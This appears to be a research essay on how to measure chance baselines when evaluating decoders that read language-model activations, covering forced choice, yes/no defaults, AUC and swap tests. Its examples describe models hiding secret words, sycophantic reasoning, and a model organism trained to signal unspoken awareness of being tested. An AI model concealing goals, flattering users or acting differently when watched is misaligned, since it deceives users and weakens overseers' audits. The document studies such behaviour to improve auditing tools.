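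Close distractors would test how precisely the decoder reads the word. The present list has a few related pairs, such as "blue" and "green" or "song" and "dance", but it has no "sun", "star" or "planet" alongside "moon". A decoder that detected only a night-sky theme would therefore still pick "moon". If accuracy fell sharply when such words were added, much of the forced-choice gain would come from detecting themes. In Bersia and Gaintseva's judged answers, the decoder rarely wrote a close associate in place of the secret word, so it seems to read the exact word when it answers successfully. This may not hold for the samples it gets right only under forced choice.

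### Keeping only answers that agree

An auditor without a list can still ask the same question several times and trust only the answers that recur. Bauer and colleagues' eight-out-of-ten filter works this way and had a precision of 94.3% on the secret words.

Out of 100 items, the filter removes all but about one of the 53 wrong answers, but it also removes more than half of the 47 right ones. A lower threshold keeps more right answers and more wrong ones.

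The filter doesn't raise the chance rate, because it selects answers without checking whether they are correct. A decoder that ignores the activations is equally likely to pass the filter whichever word is secret, so on a balanced set of twenty words, at most 5% of its answers that pass would be right on average. The maximum chance rate is higher for the groups of failures in Torrielli and colleagues' analysis, because the selection there depends on the right answer.

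Agreement measures how consistently the decoder gives an answer. If it writes a word with probability 0.9, that word passes the eight-out-of-ten filter 93% of the time, compared with 68% at probability 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. These rates are the same for right and wrong words, so a decoder that nearly always writes "secret" will pass the filter with that answer. An auditor can recognize and discard "secret", but a plausible wrong noun is harder to catch when it is repeated.

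How well the filter works therefore depends on the decoder. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests with twenty answers, a randomly chosen right answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time on Qwen3-8B, but only 72% on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, the agreement rate also overstated accuracy by about 18 points on average. Changing how random the sampling is can reduce that error. Five secret words with known answers are enough to choose a good setting, but an auditor facing a single unknown secret may not have them.

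Filtering also can't recover the words that the decoder gets right only in forced choice. In the invented example, the decoder writes "moon" in 2% of its answers, so the chance that it writes "moon" in eight answers out of ten is practically zero.

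## Why a reasoning model changes course: four options against open answers

A secret word is a single noun from a list the test's designers already have, but most questions an auditor might ask need a phrase or a sentence as an answer, and someone has to invent the wrong options. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried a question of this kind on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Such models often backtrack, which means they break off with "Wait" and revise a step. The researchers tested whether a decoder could tell from the activations why the model was about to backtrack, once with four options and once with none. The decoder was the activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B.

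### Ten right out of fifteen

For the four-option version, a language model wrote a question for each backtracking point. In the published example, the target model has reached two conflicting results, 168 and 840, and has just written "Which is correct?" The decoder has to pick the model's current state from four descriptions:

- confident in one result and checking the other
- "genuinely uncertain between two conflicting results"
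- aware that both results may be right under different interpretations
- starting afresh after abandoning both

It correctly picked the second.

The decoder scored 66% on 15 questions, which presumably means 10 right. For comparison, a language model received the text of the probed tokens, such as ". Wait" or "? Wait", instead of their activations. It scored 47%, or 7 right, which is above the nominal chance rate of 25%.

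If each answer is right with probability c, the probability of ten or more right answers is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(15, k) · c^k · (1 − c)^(15 − k), summed over k = 10 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 15. For c = 0.25 this is about 0.0008, so blind guessing is a very poor explanation of the decoder's score. For c = 0.47 it is about 0.10. The chance-adjusted score falls from (0.66 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.55 to (0.66 − 0.47)/0.53 = 0.36.

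Even the 0.10 makes the decoder look better than it should, because it treats 47% as an exact rate when it comes from seven right answers out of 15. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 21% to 73%. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, which allows for the uncertainty in both scores, gives a probability of about 0.23.

Both readers presumably answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more suitable. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one reader got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favour one reader more than coin tosses would. Jakkli and colleagues don't report the results for each question, which the test needs, but their totals mean the p-value can't be lower than 0.125. It would be 0.125, the chance of three heads in three tosses, if the decoder got right all seven questions that the text reader did and three more. At the other extreme,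 the decoder alone would be right on eight questions and the text reader alone on five, which gives 0.29.

The test had only 15 questions, too few to reliably detect the 19-point gap. If only the decoder were right on 30% of questions and only the text reader on 11%, which gives the same gap, a two-sided paired test at the 5% level would need about 90 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 15 questions may also provide less information than 15 independent ones, since several could come from the same piece of reasoning.

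### How the options give the answer away

A reader given only "? Wait" can still narrow down the four options in the published example. A model that has just asked a question and then written "Wait" is probably not confident and is unlikely to have dropped everything, which leaves two options. A reader that ruled out two options on every question and guessed between the others would score 50%, close to the text reader's 47%.

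All four options also presuppose that the model has two candidate results, so the decoder only has to detect doubt. It doesn't have to discover that there are two results, let alone find the numbers 168 and 840.

Ordinary multiple-choice tests for language models have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, and 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options. These scores show how much a reader can learn to exploit, and a reader without such training usually exploits less. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same small model scored 41% with training and 23% without.

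Machine-written options can also lower scores when a distractor is itself correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared the original MMLU with MMLU-Pro, whose extra distractors were written by language models. Automatic checks flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%. In one question, the right answer was "zero" and a distractor was "does not change". The backtracking options carry the same risk, because a model that is unsure between two results may well also suspect that both are right under different interpretations.

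How much the options reveal about the answer depends on which model writes them. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) tested a strategy of always picking the option whose topic was most common in Wikipedia. On four-option science questions, this strategy scored 39% when the largest of three Qwen models had written the distractors, but about 20% when Gemma or GPT-OSS had written them. In *SciCustom* (2026), a language model that saw the machine-written options and a simplified question scored 22%, close to random guessing. Machine-written options don't always give away the answer, but evaluators have to check the ones they use.

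The order of the options matters too. If 7 of the 15 right answers were option B, always answering "B" would score 47%. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of MMLU questions and found that four language models changed their answers on 20% to 55% of them. The remedy is to ask each question in all four rotations and average the results. The right answer then appears once in each position, so always choosing the same letter scores exactly 25%.

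### Measuring the chance rate of a written list

The 47% combines several kinds of help, which separate runs can distinguish. Every reader below gets the four options.

| Reader | What else it receives | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Nothing | What the options alone give away |
| Language model | The question and the probed words | What a guesser can do with ". Wait" |
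| Language model | The question and the preceding reasoning | What an auditor could learn by reading |
| Decoder | The question and another item's activations | The decoder's own chance rate |

The options-only run takes little compute, and the reader may not need to reason at length. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), much longer reasoning hardly raised options-only accuracy.

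In knowledge tests, a high options-only score isn't always a flaw, because a reader may infer the question from the options and then answer it properly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Balepur and colleagues found that excluding such cases cut the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. This exception doesn't apply to decoder tests, because inferring the question doesn't reveal what the target model was doing at a particular moment, which determines the right answer.

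The text reader's 47% is also only a rough estimate of how well the decoder itself would guess, since a different model may be better or worse at eliminating options. Running the decoder without activations would measure this more directly. Jakkli and colleagues did this in an experiment on censored topics in Chinese models, where the decoder recognised censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and 7 of 9 without. In the conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they call for making this a standard check.

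A swap test suits these questions even better, because so many of the probed segments read ". Wait" or "? Wait". If an evaluator swaps activations between items with identical probed words, the decoder's score against the original key includes any points it gains by eliminating options, preferring a letter or recognising the word "Wait". The evaluator should leave out swaps between items where the model changed course for the same kind of reason. If both items involve a model unsure between two results, for example, the decoder could read the swapped-in activations correctly and still earn the point.

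A decoder that depends on its input should do badly when given the input from another example. In *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), a language model guesses the hidden steps of a calculation from a list of words decoded from another model's activations. It is right 82% to 94% of the time with the correct list and about 1% of the time with a list from another example. When the researchers replaced only the two target numbers in the list, it still got both right 39% of the time for one target model. The list still contained element names, from which a language model can recall atomic numbers. Swapping the whole list is therefore a cleaner control than removing only the answer.

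Identical text can also produce different answers when the activations differ. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to target models with different secret words. The descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. A swap test of the backtracking questions would need to show the same pattern, though a planted secret may be much easier to read than a brief doubt.

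### The same question without options

For the open-ended version, Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning on arithmetic problems. A language model flagged 2,300 points where the target model changed course, and the researchers aimed for points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one example, the target model concludes that the result is −4006, then decides to verify its last step. The decoder gets only the activations for "-4006."

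At each point, the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was missing information, uncertain about something or considering alternatives, and if so, what. They did this with three choices of tokens: the five before the change of course, the word "Wait" with the preceding full stop, and both together. About 10% of the decoder's answers were correct and specific. They then removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100 of 230, or roughly 5% of the total.

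The paper gives the 10% as a share of answers but the 230 as a count out of 2,300 turning points. Each point has nine answers, from three questions and three choices of tokens. If one good answer out of nine was enough for a point to count, this result has the same any-of-many problem as Patchscopes. If the answers were also independent, a hit rate of only 1.2% per answer would produce the 10% (1 − 0.988⁹ ≈ 0.10).

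The 5% counts only the points where the decoder was right and the text reader wrong. A fair comparison also needs the points where the text reader was right and the decoder wrong. The researchers say the decoder did better than a text reader given the user's prompt and the probed words, which was correct in 51 of 181 cases (28%). But the decoder's overall rate was 10%, so the 181 cases were probably ones on which it had already done well, which would favour it. On the other hand, the filter removes answers that the decoder may really have read from the activations if the text also revealed them.

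The text reader got 0 of the 181 items right when it saw only the probed words. It scored 47% with similar information and a list of answers to choose from. The two sets of items differ, but this contrast is better evidence of what the options contribute than the decoder's two scores are.

An editing experiment shows more directly what the decoder reads. The researchers took 15 cases where the decoder had named the reason correctly, then changed the earlier reasoning but kept the probed words the same. In one case, the target model checks that 17 × 23 = 391, using an algebraic identity in the original and the last digit in the edited version. The decoder's answer changed accordingly, from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits.

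The decoder updated correctly in 8 cases, gave the same answer in 5 and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the probe. The decoder never saw that keyword as text, so it must have recovered the word from the activations. But an auditor could have read it in the sentence before the probe.

The decoder may also have had too little information. On a similar open-ended task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues report that the decoder's average grade rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with the last fifty. It matched ordinary Qwen3-8B reading the full text at about twenty activations and scored higher at fifty. This makes it less likely that the decoder was simply recovering the text, but the ordinary model had no training in answering such questions, and the researchers warn that language-model graders are noisy.

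### Why 66% and 10% are not a clean comparison

The two versions use different items. The multiple-choice version lists broad types of state, while the open version requires a specific reason. An answer such as "the model is uncertain between two results" may be too vague for the open version, though it is enough to pick the right option from the list. In a separate check of 77 probes, Jakkli and colleagues classified 49% of the decoder's responses as vague or generic.

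The four-option version has an answer key, while the open version needs a grader to judge whether each answer is correct and specific. The open questions also invite the decoder to say "not sure", which the four options don't allow.

The two scores may still describe the same ability. Suppose the decoder can state the reason at 10% of the turning points and, at the rest, picks from the four options as accurately as the text reader, which scores 47%. Its expected four-option accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.47 = 0.52, and it would get ten or more out of 15 right about one time in five. The forced-choice gain on the secret words establishes that a decoder can recognise nouns it can't state, but the published figures don't establish the same for reasons.

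### The same turning points in both formats

A better experiment would start with turning points whose reasons are known. To find them, the evaluator could correct the suspected mistake, let the target model continue and keep the case only if the backtracking stops. Many of the edits by Jakkli and colleagues stopped the backtracking, so this should be feasible.

The evaluator would then arrange the cases in groups of four, with the same probed words but different reasons. One model might have dropped a minus sign, another copied a number wrongly, a third added before multiplying and the last reached two conflicting results. Every case in the group would have the same question and these four reasons as options, in the same order. The evaluator doesn't have to invent distractors, because each option is the right answer for one of the four cases. As with the twenty secret words, this balance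 fixes the chance rate, here at exactly one in four, however plausible the options are.

The decoder first answers each case in free text, in a fresh prompt without options. The evaluator finalizes the grades for these answers before running the forced choice in a separate prompt. The open question must also make sense without the options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the multiple-choice questions they tried to convert, mostly because the questions relied on their options to show what kind of answer was wanted. Here, a person who has read the complete reasoning should be able to give the reference reason without seeing the options.

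A language model can grade the free text against the reference reason. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models agree with human graders on this task almost as well as the humans agree with each other. The grader should also receive answers from swapped activations, without labels showing which are which, to give a chance rate for the open format.

The free-text answers allow a third score. Hanna and Feng test a two-stage method in which a model answers without seeing the options and a language model then matches its answer to one of them. Applied here, the method would also allow "none of these" as a match. It would credit an answer such as "something about the sign", which is too vague for the open grade but specific enough to identify the option. Any gain in the forced choice beyond this third score would come from the decoder seeing the options.

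Suppose the decoder is tested on 200 cases in 50 groups, and it states the reason in 20 and fails in 180. Blind guessing would pick the right option in at most about 50 of those 180 failures, or 28%, by the same calculation as for the secret words. If the decoder picked the right option in 90 of them, it would be recognising reasons it had failed to state.

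## Yes/no questions and decoders that default to one answer

The chance rate is half for a yes/no question, the highest of any balanced list, compared with a quarter for a question with four options. Correcting for guessing adjusts for this higher rate, but not for decoders that answer "No" to nearly everything.

### Why a constant "No" scores 50%

Accuracy on a yes/no test combines two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of "Yes" cases that the decoder gets right, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of "No" cases that it gets right. With equal numbers of both,

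accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2

A decoder that always answers "No" has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1, so it scores 0.50 whatever activations it is given.

Bauer and colleagues ran into this when testing for sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend its answer towards what the user seems to want. The decoder receives activations from the target model's reasoning and a question such as "Is this response sycophantic?" The original activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. But before a decoder writes a word, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits measures how much more probable one token is than the other:

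d = logit("Yes") − logit("No") = log( P("Yes") / P("No") )

When Bauer and colleagues ranked the cases by d instead of reading the written answers, the same decoder had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that a random sycophantic case had a higher d than a random non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. They report that oracles based on Qwen models are especially prone to defaulting to "No".

### Six invented scores

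The decoder writes "Yes" when d is above 0 and "No" when it is below. In this invented example, it writes "No" every time.

| Case | d | Written answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −0.5 | No | Wrong |
| Sycophantic | −1.2 | No | Wrong |
| Not sycophantic | −1.5 | No | Right |
| Sycophantic | −2.0 | No | Wrong |
| Not sycophantic | −2.6 | No | Right |
| Not sycophantic | −3.1 | No | Right |

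Three of the six answers are right, so accuracy is 0.50. Pairing each sycophantic case with each non-sycophantic case gives nine pairs. The sycophantic case has the higher score in eight of them (the exception is −2.0 against −1.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.35 would turn the top two answers into "Yes" and raise accuracy to 5/6. But nobody could have picked −1.35 without knowing which cases were sycophantic, and picking it on the same six cases inflates the measured accuracy. If the six scores were in random order, the best threshold would still get 68% right on average, and at least five of six right 30% of the time.

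The threshold therefore has to come from a separate set of labelled cases. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues try 99 thresholds on such a set and use the best one for all test data, including data of a different kind. An auditor who has no labels but knows that half the cases are sycophantic could split the scores at the median, which gets four of the six cases right here. Without knowing the share, the auditor can still read the highest-scoring cases first.

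A threshold that works for one wording of a question may also fail for another. According to Bauer and colleagues, changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUC stays fairly stable.

An AUC of 0.83 also leaves room for many errors. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of about 75%, which is much better than 50% but still means that about one verdict in four is wrong.

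Ivanova and colleagues report TPR × TNR for their yes/no tasks. A constant answer gets 0 on this measure instead of 0.50. A decoder that outputs "Yes" at random with probability r gets r(1 − r) on average, so blind guessing can't exceed 0.25 on average. The measure still can't detect information in scores that all lie on one side of the threshold. The six invented scores, for example, get 0 with the threshold at 0 and 0.67 with the threshold at −1.35.

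Default answers can also make a baseline look too weak. Karvonen and colleagues tested decoders on seven kinds of yes/no question held out of training, such as whether a headline is about China. The untrained models scored near 50%, which the researchers attributed to sensitivity to the prompt format. Part of the gain from training may therefore come from a better-placed threshold between yes and no.

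Decoders can also default to one answer on open questions. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked the decoder which number the target model was about to produce. The decoder answered "the number 10" for problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. They note that the right number might still have ranked high among the decoder's likely answers, which they did not check.

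### Whether a default "No" explains the low AUCs

Bauer and colleagues call the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues on tasks such as sycophancy detection "largely a calibration artifact". In their companion post, they say only that the default answer was "part of the problem". Neither claim explains the sycophancy results well, because those were already AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold between yes and no.

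Jakkli and colleagues started from about 200 prompts in Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the target model's answer from A to B. They tested the decoder on ten cases with the hint and ten without. The reasoning in the hinted cases defended B without mentioning the user. Given activations from the target model's whole reply, the decoder had an AUC of 0.60 for telling the two groups apart. Given only the tokens just before the answer, it had an AUC of 0.55 for predicting whether the answer would be A or B. (The summary of their post gives about 0.55 for sycophancy itself.)

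A default "No" can't lower an AUC calculated from d. Subtracting 5 from all six invented scores would make the decoder far more likely to say "No", but it wouldn't change the order of the cases, so the AUC would stay the same.

There is one way to rescue the explanation. Someone can also calculate an AUC from the written answers, counting a tie between two cases as half a win. The formula then reduces to accuracy on a balanced test:

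AUC = TPR · TNR + ½ [TPR(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)TNR] = (TPR + TNR)/2

A decoder that always says "No" would get 0.50 on this version too. Jakkli and colleagues don't say which version they used. With ten cases in each group, scores from written answers must be multiples of 0.05. Both 0.60 and 0.55 are, though rounding or coincidence could also explain this.

The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter.

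| | Jakkli and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen3-32B | Probably Qwen3-8B |
| Cases | 10 with a hint and 10 without, from Scruples | Based on Scruples, number not given |
| Activations | The whole reply | The reasoning, exact window not given |
| AUC calculated from | Not stated | Gap between "Yes" and "No" |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Bauer and colleagues don't name the model for this result, but they place layer 22 at 62% of their model's depth. That implies about 36 layers, which fits Qwen3-8B.

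They also use at least 20 tokens by default, because decoders do worse with fewer, as on the backtracking questions. Using too few tokens may be why Jakkli and colleagues found little signal at most positions, but it doesn't explain the 0.60, which came from the whole reply. That score might instead reflect too many tokens, because Karvonen and colleagues supplied at most 50 activations in most of the oracle's training examples, and a reasoning model's reply can be far longer.

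Sampling noise is large with so few cases. For a decoder that reads nothing, the standard error of an AUC with ten cases in each group is

√( (10 + 10 + 1) / (12 · 10 · 10) ) ≈ 0.13

So 0.60 is less than one standard error above chance. If the true AUC were 0.83, the standard error would be about 0.10, and 0.60 would be more than two standard errors below the true value. Noise in the twenty cases is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the precision of the 0.83 is unknown.

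Jakkli and colleagues also trained a probe on the same activations, and it had an AUC of 0.77. This doesn't show that the activations reveal sycophancy, because they evaluated the probe on its training data. The probe could also have learned to recognise the answer, since every hinted case ended in B and every other case ended in A.

The default "No" convincingly explains an accuracy of 0.50 alongside an AUC of 0.83. It explains the 0.60 only if that figure came from written answers. Calculating d for the original twenty replies with the Qwen3-32B decoder would show whether it did.

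### The same words after a different prompt

Bauer and colleagues extend their explanation to a test for missing information, but the published figures fit it badly. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and one that left out something the model needed, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They took 54 neutral phrases from the target model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the decoder whether the model was missing information.

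| Prompt | Words whose activations the decoder reads | Decoder says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the reasoning on the complete prompt | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the reasoning on the incomplete prompt | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the reasoning on the complete prompt | 57% |

This decoder does not default to "No". It reports missing information in more than half the cases even when nothing is missing.

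The rows with identical words are the useful comparison, because only the context behind the activations differs. The decoder gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. The percentages correspond to 32 "missing" verdicts on complete prompts and 31 on incomplete ones, so in the one pair where the verdict changed, the decoder said "missing" for the complete prompt and "not missing" for the incomplete one, and was wrong both times. The rise to 78% could come from the wording of the target model's confused reasoning, and the decoder never named the missing item.

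The incomplete prompt could always raise d slightly but never enough to cross the threshold, which would be a difference in scores that the verdicts don't show. However, the decoder outputs "missing" about half the time, so the threshold lies near the middle of its scores, where even a modest shift should change some verdicts. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising all of them by a fifth of their standard deviation should change about four of the 54 verdicts to "missing". None changed in that direction. A shift of that size would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.56, so a signal anywhere near 0.83 would probably have shown up in the verdicts. A larger shift could go unnoticed if the scores cluster far from the threshold on both sides.

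The decoder may not be the problem, because the activations for a phrase like "No, because it's a" may contain little about whether the prompt was complete. Jakkli and colleagues report no probe for this test, and Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for AObench, say it may be impossible for activation oracles. AObench also includes a test that feeds the decoder identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report significant improvement on that test with their new training recipe, so the 53 out of 54 result may not hold for newer decoders.

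### Asking in both orders

The order of the options can bias the answer to a two-option question, just as it can with a list of four. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore asked their question in both orders. They trained a target model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The decoder read activations from before the symbol appeared and answered "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They calculated the gap between the logits for "evaluation" and "deployment" in each order, then averaged the two gaps.

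Suppose e is the evidence for "evaluation" that the decoder gets from the activations, b is its bonus for the option named first, and c is its general preference for the word "evaluation". The two gaps and their average are

- "evaluation" first: e + c + b
- "deployment" first: e + c − b
- average: e + c

Averaging removes the order bias b but leaves the word preference c, the kind of bias that makes a decoder default to "No". For a yes/no question, an evaluator could instead ask both whether the response is sycophantic and whether it is free of sycophancy, then subtract one d from the other. This would cancel a constant preference for "No" if the decoder handles the reversed question correctly.

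A constant b or c changes accuracy but not the AUC, because it shifts every case's score by the same amount. Averaging the two orders can improve an AUC only if the order bias varies from case to case. Donnelly and colleagues compared 18 ways of getting a score, combining three depths, two wordings and three treatments of order (each order alone, and their average). The best one used a single order, with "deployment" first, rather than the average, and had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts.

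Even that figure is inflated, because it is the best of the 18, chosen on the same prompts. The untrained model had a median AUC of 0.362 with the same question and depth, and 0.580 with its own best of 18. An AUC below 0.5 can still reflect information, with the sign reversed. Flipping the untrained model's scores would turn 0.362 into 0.638, which matches the trained decoder. Knowing to flip the scores requires labels, but so did choosing the best of the 18.

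Donnelly and colleagues also provide a better chance baseline than an AUC of 0.5. They scored twelve neutral directions in the activations at the same token position, choosing layers the same way as for their real probes. The 95th percentile of these AUCs was 0.692, so a decoder's AUC of 0.632 would not be unusual among them.

### What AObench counts as chance

AObench combines eleven tasks into one chance-adjusted score. Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for its yes/no items. Neither their paper nor the companion post states the chance level for each task, and they refer readers to the code instead. The task descriptions suggest rough values.

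| Task | Expected score without activations |
|---|---|
| Detecting sycophancy, by AUC | 0.50 |
| Predicting whether the model will backtrack, by AUC | 0.50 |
| Predicting its answer to a four-option exam question | 0.25 if the answers are balanced |
| Naming the secret word | At most 0.05 with twenty balanced words |
| Naming numbers in an equation | Near 0, higher if a few numbers recur |
| PersonaQA | Depends on how common each answer is |
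| Being specific or avoiding invented details, graded by a language model | No fixed value |

For the last row, an evaluator would have to measure the chance rate, for example with a swap test, because a decoder could score well on avoiding invented details by giving vague answers without using the activations.

On the sycophancy task, the original decoder's accuracy of 0.50 becomes a chance-adjusted score of 0, while its AUC of 0.83 becomes (0.83 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.66. If all eleven tasks count equally, using AUC instead of accuracy for this task raises the overall score by 0.06, nearly a third of the rise from 0.244 to 0.435 that Bauer and colleagues achieved with their training changes.

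Chance adjustment also changes how much each task counts. A raw gain of one point becomes two points on a task with a chance rate of 0.50, but only about 1.05 points on one with a chance rate of 0.05. Each yes/no task therefore influences the average almost twice as much as the secret-word task does.

The ranking of training recipes depends less on these choices, because every recipe is tested on the same tasks and Bauer and colleagues report improvement on most of them. One step is in doubt, because the paper attributes part of the gain to using activations from several layers, while the conference abstract by Bauer and colleagues says this change did not lead to substantial improvement.

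### Male or female

Some two-option tests are so easy that they don't separate good decoders from each other. In the user-gender test, the target models have learned to answer first-person questions as if the user were always a man or always a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues collect activations while the target model reads "What gender do you have on file for me?" They then tell the decoder, "Answer with 'Male' or 'Female' only. What gender is most likely being referred to?"

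The oracle scored 97.0% with activations from the whole prompt and 99.5% with only the last ten tokens. On a test of 200 questions, that would be six errors versus one. Both scores are so close to 100% that a better decoder could score only slightly higher.

The full oracle was also trained on a similar task, which asked whether a text was about a man or a woman. But a decoder trained only on the LatentQA questions reached 91%, so training on the similar task isn't essential.

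That narrower decoder scored only 65% at its second-best learning rate. Corrected for guessing, the two scores are 0.82 and 0.30. The drop could reflect a large loss of ability or a change in the decoder's default answer. A decoder that was right about every man and 30% of the women would score 65% on a balanced test, even if its logits still separated the two groups well. Comparing the logits for "Male" and "Female" would distinguish these explanations.

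A high score may also depend on very few facts. If there is one target model per gender, which the description suggests but doesn't state, the decoder has only two secrets to find, however many prompts the test uses. A decoder that detected some irrelevant difference between the two models and consistently answered "Male" for one and "Female" for the other would have a 50% chance of scoring 100%.

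A search for the correct answer that ignores capitals and word boundaries will find "male" in "female", so a decoder that always answered "Female" would score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues don't describe the matching rule for this test. Requiring an exact match after lower-casing would avoid the error, and is practical here because the decoder is told to answer with one word.

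## Numbers in long descriptions: mentioned or singled out

A natural language autoencoder isn't asked a question, so it can't default to "No". Its description may contain the right answer along with half a dozen wrong ones. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether such descriptions reveal a model's answers to maths problems. The result depends heavily on whether the answer only has to appear in the description or has to be singled out from the other numbers.

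### How the graders treat a number

The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, each with a publicly released autoencoder. They answered about 900 easy competition problems, roughly 600 from US middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools. Each model saw ten example problems with answers, then the new problem repeated five times, and had to answer immediately, without written working. Its autoencoder described the activation at the last token before the answer, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

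In one problem, Gemma had to work out how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar will buy, and it correctly answered 4. The description mentions dividing a dollar by 25 cents and suggests that "4" or "41" comes next.

Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the median was the final grade. An output is "mentioned" if it appears anywhere in the description as a possible answer. It is "singled out" if a reader could tell with reasonable confidence that this number, rather than another in the text, will be the output. Three published descriptions of Gemma's activations show the difference.

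| Gemma's output | Numbers written as digits in the description | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6, 10, 12 | Mentioned only |
| 15 | 2, 4, 5, 15, 20 | Singled out, with some doubt |
| 200 | 0.1, 1, 200 | Singled out clearly |

The "mentioned" grade is in effect a containment match. A pattern search that finds the output anywhere in the description, with no digit directly before or after it (so 4 doesn't match 41), gives the same result as the graders in over 98% of cases where the target model was wrong and over 99% where it was right. The graders had instructions to ignore numbers that clearly played another role, such as the 1 in "1 kilometer", but with agreement this close, that instruction can rarely have changed a grade.

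### The scores on the easiest problems

Hu and Greenblatt focus on the 123 easiest problems, because a model that can't attempt a problem may have no reasoning for the decoder to describe. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of them right. The Qwen descriptions were much less informative.

| Target model's output | Problems | Mentioned | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, correct | 45 | 84% | 42% |
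| Gemma, wrong | 78 | 47% | 0% |
| Llama, correct | 45 | 78% | 44% |
| Llama, wrong | 78 | 38% | 10% |

Of Gemma's 763 wrong outputs, the descriptions reveal 44% by the looser standard (the number is mentioned) and 3% by the stricter one (the number is singled out).

A decoder can score low even if it works well, because the target model may not have computed its output by the layer the decoder reads. Linear probes on Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of its output about 80% of the time. On the layer that the autoencoder reads, they did no better than always predicting "1", which is right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so this is only weak evidence that Gemma hasn't computed its output by that layer.

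### Chance when a description lists several numbers

*Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without written reasoning, grades competition maths by matching an integer and gives the random baseline as 0%. That baseline is about right when a model writes one integer and there are many possible answers, but it is far too low for a description that lists several integers.

Suppose a problem has M plausible answers, all equally likely to be the target model's output. The description names m of them, for reasons that have nothing to do with the output. Each named number is the output with probability 1/M, and only one of them can be, so the probabilities add up:

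P(mentioned) = m · (1/M) = m/M

One problem is to find the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4, which can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The description of Gemma's activation suggests 0, 1 and 3 as answers (and 4, which is impossible), so it would contain a randomly chosen remainder three times out of four. It includes the correct answer, 3, but not Gemma's actual output, 2.

Most problems have a larger pool of plausible answers, but longer descriptions also cover more of the pool. For a decoder that reads a share p of the outputs, replacing 1/k with m/M in the guessing formula gives an expected score of p + (1 − p) · m/M. The table uses a pool of 20 answers.

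| Distinct numbers listed (m) | Score if the decoder reads nothing | Score if it reads 20% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The score in the last column more than doubles when a description contains twelve numbers instead of three, although the decoder reads the same share of outputs. Each extra number works much like an extra output under the any-of-32 rule for Patchscopes. This measure would therefore favour the wordier of two autoencoders. Hu and Greenblatt note that the autoencoders for Claude write much longer descriptions than the one for Gemma.

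The published descriptions contain roughly three to eight distinct numbers, often listed as alternatives at the end. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from the same Gemma and Llama autoencoders against the text the target model had read. That text contradicted or did not support about 76% of the descriptions' claims.

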